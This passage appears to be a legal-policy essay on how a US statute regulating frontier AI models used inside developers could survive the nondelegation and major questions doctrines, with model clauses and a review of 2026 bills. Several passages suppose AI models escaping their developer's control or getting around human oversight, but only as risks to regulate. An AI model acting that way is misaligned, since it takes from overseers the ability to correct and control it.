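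The reporting rule would be the easiest of the four sample rules to justify, because its purpose is to get information the agency lacks. For the safeguard rule, the agency could cite public accounts of the specific failures behind the Hugging Face break-in. For the license rule, it would have to explain what a developer must show to get permission and why a less expensive requirement would not do. The research limit would be the hardest to justify, because the agency would have to explain why it capped automated research at a particular point, and the companies it wants to regulate hold most of the evidence about where the danger begins.

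## The nondelegation doctrine and how much power Congress may hand over

If Congress passed a statute that plainly let the Commerce Department license AI models before a developer's own staff used them, the department could satisfy both *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine, because both concern what a statute authorizes. A developer could still argue that the statute is unconstitutional under the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much of its lawmaking power Congress may give away. Clear wording would be no defense, and if the developer won, the department would lose the power until Congress passed a narrower statute.

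The developer would be unlikely to win a nondelegation challenge. The Supreme Court has struck down grants of power to the executive branch on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

### The intelligible-principle test

The Constitution vests "all legislative Powers" it grants in Congress, which may not transfer them. But Congress may leave an agency some discretion in carrying out a law. Since *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has judged whether a statute stays within this limit by asking whether it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court's latest major decision on the doctrine, Justice Kagan explained that a statute usually passes if it makes clear what general policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends, and if courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the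 law.

Congress must give an agency more guidance when it grants more power. It can leave the definition of a "country" grain elevator almost entirely to the agency, but it must give much more guidance on rules that affect the whole economy. A statute authorizing only the reporting rule would therefore need less detail than one authorizing the research limit.

Both provisions that failed in 1935 came from the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law:

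- In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the President could ban the transport of certain petroleum products, but the statute gave no criterion for deciding whether or when to do so.
- In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, the President could approve "codes of fair competition" for industries throughout the country, guided by little more than the general aim of economic recovery.

The Court has since upheld instructions to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates and to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The justices read each phrase together with the rest of its statute, which narrowed its meaning, although the phrases alone sound nearly as vague as the ones that failed.

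### Gorsuch's stricter test

The Supreme Court came close to reviving the doctrine in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register and let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of that duty to people convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy, who went to prison before the law passed and never registered after his release, argued that this gave the Attorney General unlimited discretion over whether such people had to register. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law to require their registration as soon as feasible, and upheld it on that reading. She warned that if this delegation was unconstitutional, most of government was too.

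Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the test in an appropriate case. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. Justice Kavanaugh took no part, but when the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case a few months later, he wrote that Gorsuch's analysis "may warrant further consideration". He, Alito and the three dissenters seemed to make five votes for changing the test.

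Gorsuch would allow three kinds of delegation, as SCOTUSblog summarizes them:

1. Congress makes the policy and leaves the executive to "fill up the details".
2. Congress sets the rule and leaves the executive to find the facts that determine how it applies.
3. Congress gives the executive broad discretion over a subject where it already has some power of its own, such as foreign affairs.

Legal Planet's *Justice Gorsuch v. the Administrative State* (2019) examines how much of modern regulation would survive this test, and notes that even an agency filling in details would need a standard from the statute. The current test differs mainly in letting agencies make some policy judgments if Congress has guided them, whereas Gorsuch wants Congress to make the policy decisions itself.

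### The phone-bill case

*Consumers' Research* concerned a charge on most American phone bills. Congress requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC sets the rate every quarter, and for the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2 percent of covered revenue. The statute sets no maximum rate or total. It requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support what it calls universal service.

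An appeals court struck the scheme down, and the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The challengers argued that Congress must set a numerical limit whenever it lets an agency raise money. Kagan replied that a statute letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass that test without meaningfully limiting the agency. She found enough guidance in the statute's wording. The word "sufficient" means the FCC must raise enough to fund the program, but not far more than it needs. The statute also identifies who should benefit, and it limits the subsidies to services that are affordable, essential and already used by most households.

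The most useful part of the opinion for AI concerns changing technology. Congress had described universal service as an "evolving level" of service for the FCC to define periodically. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine the program at will. Kagan answered that a program limited to landlines would have become obsolete long ago, and that the FCC could change which services it funded but not the criteria for choosing them. An AI agency could make the same argument for updating its tests as models improve.

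Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued that the scheme failed even the existing test, so he did not apply his own. He saw the charge as a tax, for which Congress must set a rate or perhaps a cap. He wrote that even an absurd cap would help, because voters would know which members of Congress had approved it. He also objected that the statute listed many competing factors and left the FCC to balance them. Kagan avoided that problem by reading the main criteria as mandatory, which Gorsuch called rewriting the statute. An AI law that told an agency to "consider" safety, innovation, competition and national security would raise the same dispute.

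The majority declined to decide whether two provisions on "advanced" and "additional" services gave the FCC enough guidance, because nobody had challenged them specifically.

Kavanaugh joined the majority and argued that the end of Chevron deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine had already reduced the danger of broad delegations. He was still troubled by delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the President could not freely fire, and suggested that the Court might apply a stricter test to those delegations. *Trump v. Slaughter* has mostly removed that concern, because the President could now probably fire the members of any AI commission that Congress created.

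### What the tariff opinions added

The Supreme Court decided the 2026 tariff case on the statute's meaning and did not rule on a nondelegation claim, but several justices wrote about delegation.

Gorsuch based the major questions doctrine on Article I of the Constitution, which also underlies the nondelegation doctrine. In *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, Amar (2026) considers this account more careful and thorough than anything in the Court's earlier opinions.

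Thomas would instead apply the nondelegation doctrine only to "core" legislative power, which he defines as the power to make general rules of private conduct under which violators can lose their life, liberty or property. His examples of powers that Congress must keep include internal taxes and laws against counterfeiting, according to Law&Crime. Congress could freely delegate other powers. These include power over foreign commerce, because Thomas regards trading abroad as a privilege, not a right. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the dissent as a thorough study of how the doctrine should apply to each kind of power.

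For AI, Thomas's distinction would separate domestic rules from export controls. A fine for using an unlicensed model inside an American company would take property for breaking a general rule of conduct, so Congress would have to make that rule itself. But Congress could let the Commerce Department control exports of the same model while giving it hardly any guidance. One objection, published on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, is that Thomas treats many of the powers in Article I as not really legislative, although the Constitution introduces them as "legislative Powers".

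Kavanaugh and Gorsuch also allow Congress to delegate more broadly in foreign affairs, so a nondelegation challenge to the export-control statute is unlikely to succeed. This leeway has risks as well as benefits. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad delegations over emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects Gorsuch's remedy. An official used powers of this kind to issue the June order on Anthropic's models, and the nondelegation doctrine would have been a poor defense against it.

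### Three sample clauses

Suppose Congress were considering three clauses for an AI statute:

1. **The broad clause:** "The Secretary shall issue rules necessary to protect the public from advanced AI."
2. **The named-risk clause:** "The Secretary shall issue rules to reduce the risk that a model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations will help someone make a biological weapon, disable critical infrastructure or escape its developer's control."
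3. **The threshold clause:** "The Secretary may raise or lower that threshold after finding that models below it pose those risks, or that models above it do not."

| Clause | Current test | Gorsuch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Probably survives, if a court reads it narrowly | Fails |
| Named-risk | Passes | Uncertain |
| Threshold | Passes | Probably passes |

A developer challenging the broad clause would point out that it does not define "advanced AI" or specify the harms it covers, so the Secretary could use it against weapons, job losses or false news stories. Since companies in nearly every industry use AI, the developer could compare the clause to the industrial codes in *Schechter*. The government would cite the air quality case, *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), and argue that "necessary" sets an upper limit just as "sufficient" did. The comparison with *Whitman* is imperfect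 because the Clean Air Act tied the EPA to particular pollutants and to scientific criteria about their effects.

A court would probably avoid the constitutional question by reading the clause narrowly. In the 1980 benzene case, a plurality required OSHA to find a significant risk partly because a looser reading might have been an unconstitutional delegation. A judge could similarly limit the clause to serious physical dangers. The statute would remain valid, but the Secretary would have less power than its wording suggests. The clause doesn't mention licenses or limits on research, so it would be weak support for either under the major questions doctrine.

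The broad clause would very likely fail Gorsuch's test, because Congress would not have decided which dangers matter, which companies to regulate or how much safety to require.

The named-risk clause answers the first two of those questions, which should be enough under the current test. *Whitman* held that a statute need not specify how much of a harm is too much, which undercuts an objection the developer might raise, that "reduce" doesn't say by how much. Gorsuch might accept the clause if it let the Secretary set only testing and security requirements, since those look like details. If it also let the Secretary halt automated research, he could reasonably say that Congress had left the most important policy choice to an official.

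The threshold clause fits Gorsuch's second category because the Secretary's power depends on a finding of fact. The 1928 *Hampton* case is a good precedent. Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on a chemical, barium dioxide, and let the President change it by up to 50 percent to offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad. In *Consumers' Research*, Gorsuch emphasized both the numerical bounds and the specific facts the President had to find.

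The threshold clause has no such bounds. A 50 percent band around 10^26 would run from 5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. That may be too narrow for a technology that changes this quickly, and Gorsuch has not said how wide a band he would accept. The required finding also involves more judgment than a comparison of production costs. A finding that models below the threshold have passed a specified test would be more purely factual than a finding that they pose those risks.

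Criminal penalties would make all three clauses more vulnerable. Berry (2026) argues in *Congress Can't Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes* that the Supreme Court should stop agencies from creating crimes. Current law does not bar them from doing so. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court unanimously upheld the Attorney General's power to ban a new drug temporarily, even though making or selling the drug then became a crime. The Court left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance in criminal cases, because the drug statute was specific enough to meet even a stricter standard.

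### Outside auditors and industry standards

Many proposals for AI rely on private auditors or industry-written standards. This raises a delegation problem when the law makes a private body's judgment binding on other companies. A voluntary arrangement such as the White House accord raises no such problem, because it binds nobody.

The Supreme Court set the main limits on giving regulatory power to private companies in two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court was especially troubled that companies could regulate others whose interests conflicted with theirs. Congress then let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked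 under the agency's authority.

The Court applied the same distinction in *Consumers' Research*. A private nonprofit company estimates what the phone subsidies will cost each quarter, and the FCC uses those estimates to set the rate. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped them. Kagan answered that how often an agency rejects private advice does not matter, as long as the advice cannot take effect without the agency's approval. The FCC also appoints the company's board, approves its budget and decides appeals from its actions without deferring to the company.

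An AI agency could therefore use private judgments in several ways:

- **Audits.** An auditor may inspect a developer's security and report what it finds, if the agency decides whether the developer broke the rule.
- **Certificates.** An agency may require a certificate from a private testing laboratory if the agency sets the passing standard and hears appeals. If the laboratory chooses the standard and its refusal is final, a private company is deciding who may use a model.
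- **Industry standards.** An agency may adopt a published standard as its own rule. It should not bind developers to whatever the latest version says, because the standards body could then change the law by itself. Federal Register regulations already limit a rule that refers to an outside publication to the edition approved at the time.

A recent dispute over horse racing shows how much the agency's control matters. In 2020 Congress gave a private body the job of writing national safety and doping rules, and the FTC could only check that they were consistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck this down in November 2022. Congress amended the law the next month so that the FTC could change the rules, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023. The Fifth Circuit later accepted the new rulemaking process too but objected to the private body's enforcement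 powers. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2025 and told the court to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. Letting private auditors investigate and punish developers would be legally riskier than letting them write reports.

An agency also needs permission from Congress to let outsiders make decisions for it. The D.C. Circuit held in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004) that an agency cannot assume it has that permission merely because the statute doesn't forbid the arrangement.

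Justice Jackson doubts that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation, because its text doesn't mention one. Even if she is right, a startup could object on due process grounds to a standards board run by its largest competitors.

### How serious is the threat to an AI statute?

Opponents of AI regulation can fairly say that the doctrine still has force. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court tested the statute carefully before upholding it, and three justices would have struck it down. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from invalidating a statute in a future case.

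But the five votes that seemed to exist after *Gundy* did not appear in 2025. Roberts and Kavanaugh both joined Kagan's opinion, as did Justice Barrett. The Yale blog Notice & Comment concludes that the Court is losing interest in reviving the doctrine, most likely because its other changes to administrative law already address the majority's concerns. In June 2026 the justices also declined to hear a case about the EPA's climate authority, avoiding what Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, calls a broader fight over limits on Congress's power. (A refusal to hear a case is weak evidence, since the Court refuses nearly all of them.)

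Under current law, an AI statute that states its purpose, defines which developers it covers and sets some limits on the agency would very probably survive a nondelegation challenge. Judges are much more likely to read a vague clause narrowly than to strike it down.

Kavanaugh's reassurance does not extend to clear statutes, because the major questions doctrine restrains an agency only where the statute is unclear. Gorsuch wrote in his 2025 dissent that no rule of interpretation helps when Congress gives up its power "clearly and unmistakably". A statute that expressly let an agency license or halt any AI work, for any reason, would do this, and the nondelegation doctrine would be the main constitutional check on its breadth. Even justices who don't want to revive the doctrine might find such a statute too similar to the ones the Court struck down in 1935.

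## How to draft a statute that would survive

A statute on in-house AI would have to give an agency power clearly enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine and limit that power enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. Congress has done both before, and its laws on tobacco and nuclear energy contain much of the wording a drafter would need. The tobacco law has survived challenges on these grounds.

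### How Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco

Nine years after the Supreme Court held in *Brown & Williamson* that the FDA could not regulate tobacco as a drug, Congress gave the agency authority over tobacco. The 2009 Act covers cigarettes, three other named kinds of tobacco, and any other tobacco product that the Secretary of Health and Human Services "by regulation deems" to be subject to it. In 2016 the FDA used this last clause to extend the Act to e-cigarettes, which had barely reached the American market when Congress was writing it. E-cigarette makers then needed the FDA's permission to sell new products, and some makers estimated that a single application could cost more than $2 million.

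Vaping companies argued that Congress had given the Secretary no guidance on which products to add. Judge Smith (2020), in *Big Time Vapes v. Food & Drug Administration*, rejected that argument for the Fifth Circuit, for reasons a drafter can use:

- Congress put its purposes and findings into the text of the Act, where a court can rely on them.
- It defined "tobacco product", so the Secretary can add only things made or derived from tobacco for people to consume.
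- It named four products itself, which helped confine the Secretary to a narrow category.
- It made many of the key regulatory choices, including the requirement of permission for new products.

In June 2026 another e-cigarette company challenged the same clause, this time under the major questions doctrine, and lost. Judge Wilson (2026), in *VDX Distro v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, wrote that the company was really making a nondelegation argument, which the court had already rejected.

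The company also complained that the Act's approval standard was too vague. The FDA must refuse an application unless selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Wilson answered that this standard guides the FDA and prohibits nothing by itself. The company's own duty not to sell e-cigarettes without permission was clear. An AI statute could likewise pair a simple ban on unlicensed use with a more flexible standard for granting the license.

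The Fifth Circuit has struck down other delegations, including the phone-bill charge and the first horse-racing law, so its acceptance of this one carries some weight. But the judges in 2026 had to follow the 2020 decision, so their ruling was not an independent endorsement. Tobacco is also much easier to define than a dangerous AI model. Congress also wrote that nothing in the Act should "establish a precedent with regard to any other industry" (United States Code, *Tobacco Products*, 2010). That sentence affects how courts read the Act, but it doesn't stop Congress from copying the design.

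### Licenses and secrets under the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act is a closer match for in-house AI because its licensing requirement doesn't depend on a sale. Since 1954 the Act has let private companies run nuclear reactors, but a company needs a license to build, possess or use one. A company that used all the electricity itself would still need the license.

The Act also controls information directly. The original 1946 version kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on atomic information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The controls now cover "Restricted Data", which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines as all data on designing atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (plutonium, enriched uranium and similar substances) or using that material to generate energy. The Act ties these controls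 to licensing by requiring applicants for a reactor license to agree in writing not to give anyone access to Restricted Data until the government has vetted that person, under a section of the United States Code on security restrictions.

Under the United States Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, officials must also keep reviewing the secret data and release whatever can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The controls therefore start broad and shrink, while the tobacco law starts with four products and grows. Starting broad suited a field where the government had done most of the secret work. If Congress started broad with AI research, thousands of harmless experiments would stay under federal control until an agency released them.

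A drafter should be more careful about copying the Act's licensing criteria. The government must refuse a reactor license that would be "inimical" to national security or public safety, which gives officials wide discretion. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit described the Act as virtually unique in how freely it let the agency choose its methods. Justice Gorsuch would probably want a new law to give the agency more guidance.

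### Findings and definitions

The model clauses below give the job to the Secretary of Commerce.

> Sec. 1. Congress finds that an AI model can cause serious harm before its developer releases it, including while employees use it or while it carries out AI research. Congress also finds that the Department of Commerce has the expertise to assess that danger.

This finding counters the argument that Congress was thinking only of products. The sentence on expertise is there because a lack of expertise is one of the things that make judges suspicious of an agency. In the tobacco law, Congress similarly found that the FDA had the necessary scientific expertise and the FTC did not.

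Congressional findings grant an agency no power, and they can be used against it. If the findings mention only hacking and weapons, a judge may doubt that the law covers anything else. But if the law lists too many purposes, challengers can argue that they conflict with one another, as the companies in *Big Time Vapes* argued about the tobacco law. The companies lost, but the argument would be stronger against a law with less closely related aims.

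> Sec. 2. "Covered model" means a general-purpose AI model whose training has used, or will use, more than 10^26 computational operations, whether or not anyone outside the developer has access to it. "Developer" includes all companies under common control. "Internal use" means any use of a model by its developer, including in AI research.

These definitions avoid the argument over whether staff use counts as "deployment". The words "will use" cover a model that is still in training. The phrase about common control keeps a developer from escaping the law by moving its training to a subsidiary. The tobacco law uses that phrase when it counts a small manufacturer's employees.

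The threshold is the weak part. A company could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations, or train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, and perhaps still produce a model just as dangerous. The threshold would also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years.

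### Powers and their limits

> Sec. 3. The Secretary may by rule require developers to (1) report on the training and internal use of covered models; (2) test those models; (3) secure them against theft and loss of control; (4) obtain a license before internal use begins; and (5) limit the AI research that a covered model does without human approval. The Secretary may order a developer to halt the training or internal use of a covered model.

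This clause satisfies the major questions doctrine because it names each power, so even a judge who wanted specific authority would find it. The first item covers the reporting rule, the second and third cover the safeguard rule, the fourth covers the license rule, and the fifth covers the research limit.

A list also lets challengers argue that Congress withheld any power it left out. In the tariff case, the absence of tariffs from a long list of powers counted heavily against the President. A similar argument succeeded in 2023, when the Fifth Circuit held that the Atomic Energy Act's licensing provisions did not allow a private company to store used reactor fuel far from any reactor. The Supreme Court reversed in *NRC v. Texas* without deciding that question. Adding "and other necessary measures" to the list would help with small matters such as record formats, but judges usually read such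 phrases to cover only things similar to the items listed.

Including the word "halt" would also lose the votes of some members of Congress who would support a bill that only required reports and tests. If the sponsors remove the word to win those votes, the agency should assume that it doesn't have the power to order a halt.

> Sec. 4. The Secretary shall define "AI research" and "loss of control" by regulation. The Secretary may by regulation move the threshold in section 2 to any number from 10^25 to 10^28 operations, after finding that the models added by the change pose a danger listed in section 5, or that the models removed by the change pose no such danger.

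*Loper Bright* allows Congress to expressly delegate the power to define terms. *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a white paper for lawyers who defend agencies, points out that the Court's examples of such delegations all use explicit language. One, from a nuclear safety law, refers to a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". A drafter should be equally direct rather than rely on a judge to infer the power from a vague term.

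The required finding and the outer limits on the threshold answer a nondelegation challenge. Justice Gorsuch might still object, because the highest permitted threshold is a thousand times the lowest.

The power to define terms also lets a hostile Secretary define them narrowly. Section 2 therefore defines "internal use" in the statute and leaves only the less settled terms to the Secretary. The tobacco law similarly lets the FDA extend coverage to more products but not remove cigarettes. It also exempts warehouses that only clean or dry tobacco leaf, unless the Secretary decides by rule that they should be regulated to protect public health. Congress could exempt university laboratories on similar terms.

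> Sec. 5. The Secretary may use these powers only to reduce the risk that a covered model will help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, disable critical infrastructure, break into outside computer systems or escape its developer's control. The Secretary shall grant a license when the developer shows that the model has passed the tests the rules require. A halt requires a finding of immediate danger and ends after 30 days unless a federal court extends it.

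This clause supplies the limits that section 3 lacks. It lists dangers to reduce instead of factors to balance, and Gorsuch's complaint about the phone-bill law was that it listed factors to balance. The words "shall grant" also help with due process. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress spell out what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Under this clause, it begins when the model passes the tests.

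The list of dangers will miss some. If models turned out to be very good at manipulating financial markets, the Secretary could do nothing about that danger until Congress amended the law.

Section 5 also makes the developer prove that its model has passed. When evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. In the *VDX* case, the FDA refused to approve menthol e-cigarettes because the company had not shown that they helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones did. If nobody yet knows how to show that a model will stay under control, a similar burden would in effect ban it. If the Secretary had to prove danger instead, a model could go into use whenever the agency had too little time or access to test it. Congress should decide who bears the burden itself, because that choice may decide more cases than the rest of the clause.

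### Speed, review and severability

> Sec. 6. The Secretary shall issue the first rules within 180 days. White House review of a rule under this Act may last no more than 14 days. If delay would create a serious danger, the Secretary may issue a rule before taking comments, but the rule expires after 270 days unless the Secretary has considered comments and reissued it. The Secretary shall decide each license application within 30 days.

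According to Mark and Scher, an important rule can spend 210 to 240 days in public comment and White House review under the usual procedure, not counting the agency's drafting time. The two White House reviews can take up to 90 days each. If a complicated rule gets a 180-day comment period, the total can reach 360 days.

An agency can already skip advance comments for "good cause", and Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey that found agencies issued about a third of their rules without notice. But the exception is risky to rely on. Courts accepted it for a 2003 rule that kept people considered security risks from holding pilot's licenses, while a district judge rejected it for the CDC's mask requirement on public transportation. A statute that expressly let the agency skip advance comments would avoid most of that dispute. The agency would get fewer comments from people who know the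 technology, though, and so would have a weaker record if a developer sued.

The agency can also adjust its approach through individual license decisions. In *VDX*, the company argued that the FDA should have used notice and comment before comparing menthol products with tobacco-flavored ones. Wilson disagreed, because the FDA was developing a way to evaluate applications and had not set a fixed limit on what products could contain. An AI agency could likewise demand better evidence as tests improve, and Congress should allow this by defining "tests" broadly enough that the rules needn't name each one.

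A 30-day deadline has little effect unless the statute says what happens when the agency misses it. The statute could treat the model as approved, which protects developers from an agency that stalls but also approves models that overloaded staff haven't finished reviewing. It would be safer to let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

> Sec. 7. A developer may challenge a rule or order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, or later as a defense if the Secretary enforces it. The court shall decide questions of law independently and accept findings of fact that substantial evidence supports. It shall rule within seven days on a request to suspend a halt.

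Congress could instead bar most lawsuits, as it did for export controls. That would spare the agency some defeats, but the drawbacks would outweigh this benefit. A court is more likely to accept a broad delegation if judges can check that the agency has stayed within it, and developers could bring constitutional claims anyway. Allowing later challenges also protects a startup founded after the 60 days have run out.

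Judicial review causes delay and risks exposing secrets. The tobacco law addresses the second problem by keeping companies' confidential business information from the public while letting officials use it in proceedings under the Act, according to the United States Code. An AI law should protect developers' test results in the same way.

> Sec. 8. If a court holds any part of this Act invalid, the rest remains in force. If it holds a change to the threshold invalid, the previous threshold applies.

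The first sentence is standard, and the tobacco law has a longer version. It keeps the reporting rule in force if a court strikes down the research limit. Including it has almost no downside, but it works only if each power can function alone. For example, if the only penalty for poor security were losing a license, the security rules would be unenforceable once a court struck down the licenses.

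Claims that a rule restricts speech or takes property are separate grounds of attack, and good delegation does not cure them.

### Detail that lasts and detail that ages

Developers can introduce new training methods in months, while Congress may not return to a subject for ten years. A statute that specified every test would therefore be clear and well bounded but soon out of date. One that directed the Secretary only to "keep advanced AI safe" would avoid that problem but be vulnerable under both doctrines.

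The conflict is less severe than it looks because the two doctrines require different kinds of detail. The major questions doctrine requires Congress to grant a power clearly, such as the power to license. The nondelegation doctrine requires a purpose and limits. Neither requires Congress to choose the right test for hacking ability. In 2036, "license" will still mean much the same thing and biological weapons will still be dangerous. The parts of a statute that become outdated quickly are mostly the thresholds and test methods, which are also the easiest to leave to an agency.

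Some conflict remains, since the threshold also determines which companies the law covers, and Gorsuch thinks Congress should make choices of that kind. Drafters have several ways to keep such a number current:

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Updating by criteria | The agency changes the number after making a finding that the statute requires | An unwilling agency may never make the finding |
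| Fallback threshold | The number in the statute applies until the agency validly changes it | The number may be badly out of date |
| Sunset date | A power ends on a fixed date unless Congress renews it | Congress may let it lapse by accident |
| Return to Congress | A large change waits for Congress to review or approve it | Congress may be slow or divided |

Suppose that in 2029 a new method lets developers build an equally dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would not cover it. Under section 4, the Secretary could test a few such models, publish a finding and lower the threshold to 10^25. If a court rejected the finding, section 8 would restore the old threshold, so the largest models would stay covered during the dispute.

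Returning to Congress gives a large change more legitimacy, but drafters must choose the method carefully. For about 50 years, Congress wrote laws that let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the President's signature. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), when nearly 300 such provisions existed. A statute can still delay a change while Congress considers passing a law to stop it. The Atomic Energy Act does this for additions to its list of special nuclear materials. Regulators must find that the substance can release substantial atomic energy and that listing it serves national security. The President must agree in writing, and the change then waits 30 days while Congress is in session.

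The statute could also bar the agency from moving the threshold outside the range in section 4 without Congress's approval. Even Justice Gorsuch would have little ground to object, because Congress itself would be making the law. But both houses would have to pass any such change, and they might never do so.

Sunset dates are best reserved for the strongest powers. A whole statute can expire by default, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025. If the power to halt were the only part to expire after five years, developers would still have to file reports and secure their models while Congress debated renewal.

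Under current law, letting the agency update the threshold using criteria in the statute would probably be enough, and a fallback threshold is an easy way to protect against a loss in court. The waiting period and the sunset would mainly guard against a stricter nondelegation test or an agency that used its powers badly.

### Penalties after Jarkesy

An agency also needs a way to punish violations. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud in its own hearings. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "suits at common law", meaning cases of the kind that ordinary law courts once heard. The Court reasoned that those courts imposed fines meant to punish, and that securities fraud resembles the fraud claims they heard.

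A fine for careless containment might resemble an old negligence claim, so a developer could probably demand a jury. A fine for a late report resembles no such claim, and the Court has allowed agencies to hear some cases about purely statutory duties. But in *Jarkesy* the Court called the remedy the most important factor, so a careful drafter would not rely on the difference between the two fines.

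The Court gave drafters a safer procedure to copy on June 4, 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FCC had ordered four phone companies to pay fines for failing to protect customers' location data, including about $57 million from AT&T. The justices upheld the procedure 8–1 because the orders were not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the case from the beginning before a jury. The FCC's findings have no legal weight at that trial. The fine accrues no interest in the meantime, and the FCC may not use the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings.

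The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* notes that the Court relied partly on an explicit right to a jury in the statute. An AI law should therefore include one:

> Sec. 9. The Secretary may propose a fine for a violation of this Act. The developer owes nothing until the government proves the violation at trial. The developer may demand a jury, and the Secretary's findings have no weight at trial. No interest accrues before judgment, and the Secretary may not hold an unpaid fine against the developer.

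The drawback is that the Secretary may wait years for the money and depends on Justice Department lawyers, who may decline to bring the case. Congress could let the Commerce Department use its own lawyers. It could also let developers choose between an agency hearing and a federal court, an option the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision arguably supports.

The ban on holding an unpaid fine against the developer could cause a problem in a licensing system. If a developer let a model escape, the Secretary would want to consider that before granting its next license. The statute should allow this, as long as the agency proves the escape again with evidence rather than just citing the fine.

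Halts and license refusals are easier to defend under the Seventh Amendment than fines. Courts without juries historically issued orders to stop doing something, and refusing a license collects no money. The agency could therefore stop a dangerous model quickly and litigate the fine later.

### Who should hold the power

Congress might want to give the job to an independent commission, so that a President could not favor or punish particular developers. The usual way to make a commission independent is to let the President remove its members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but the Supreme Court took that option away in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Six justices held that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the FTC because the agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court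 upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, but for historical reasons that could not apply to an AI regulator.

The Court left open the status of bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress might therefore create a protected institute that tests models and publishes the results, while the Secretary of Commerce decides how to respond. But if a failed test automatically blocked a model, a court might conclude that the institute was exercising executive power.

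The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that a commission could also keep some independence through its voting rules. Suppose it had five members and needed four votes to halt a model. If two members opposed a halt, the President could fire them, but the remaining three could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement. This would protect developers from a President who wanted to punish them, but it would not stop a President who wanted no enforcement. In an emergency, the fourth vote might also come too late. For a law that depends on fast decisions, a single Secretary with firm limits and quick court review is probably the better choice.

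*Slaughter* also strengthens the case for a sunset date. Gorsuch warned in a concurring opinion that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from agencies that the President now controls. If the power to halt AI work expired after five years, a President who wanted to keep it would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

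## How current federal bills and state laws grant this power

Two 2026 House proposals would give the Commerce Department express authority over AI models that a company uses only in-house. Six House members, three from each party, released the first, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as a discussion draft in June. Seven weeks later, they introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is limited to frontier models. California and New York have already enacted laws that cover internal use, but these mostly require companies to disclose information.

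### The June discussion draft

The June draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each would have to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

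The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue the regulations "necessary to carry out" these provisions. The draft also lists subjects for the regulations, including thresholds and methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would probably treat this wording as a grant of discretion. The Secretary could plausibly use it to require a containment test for models that only staff use, but could not order a company to stop using such a model.

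The draft has three weaknesses on internal use:

- It tells a new Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set up a confidential channel for reports on internal use, but never clearly requires developers to send any.
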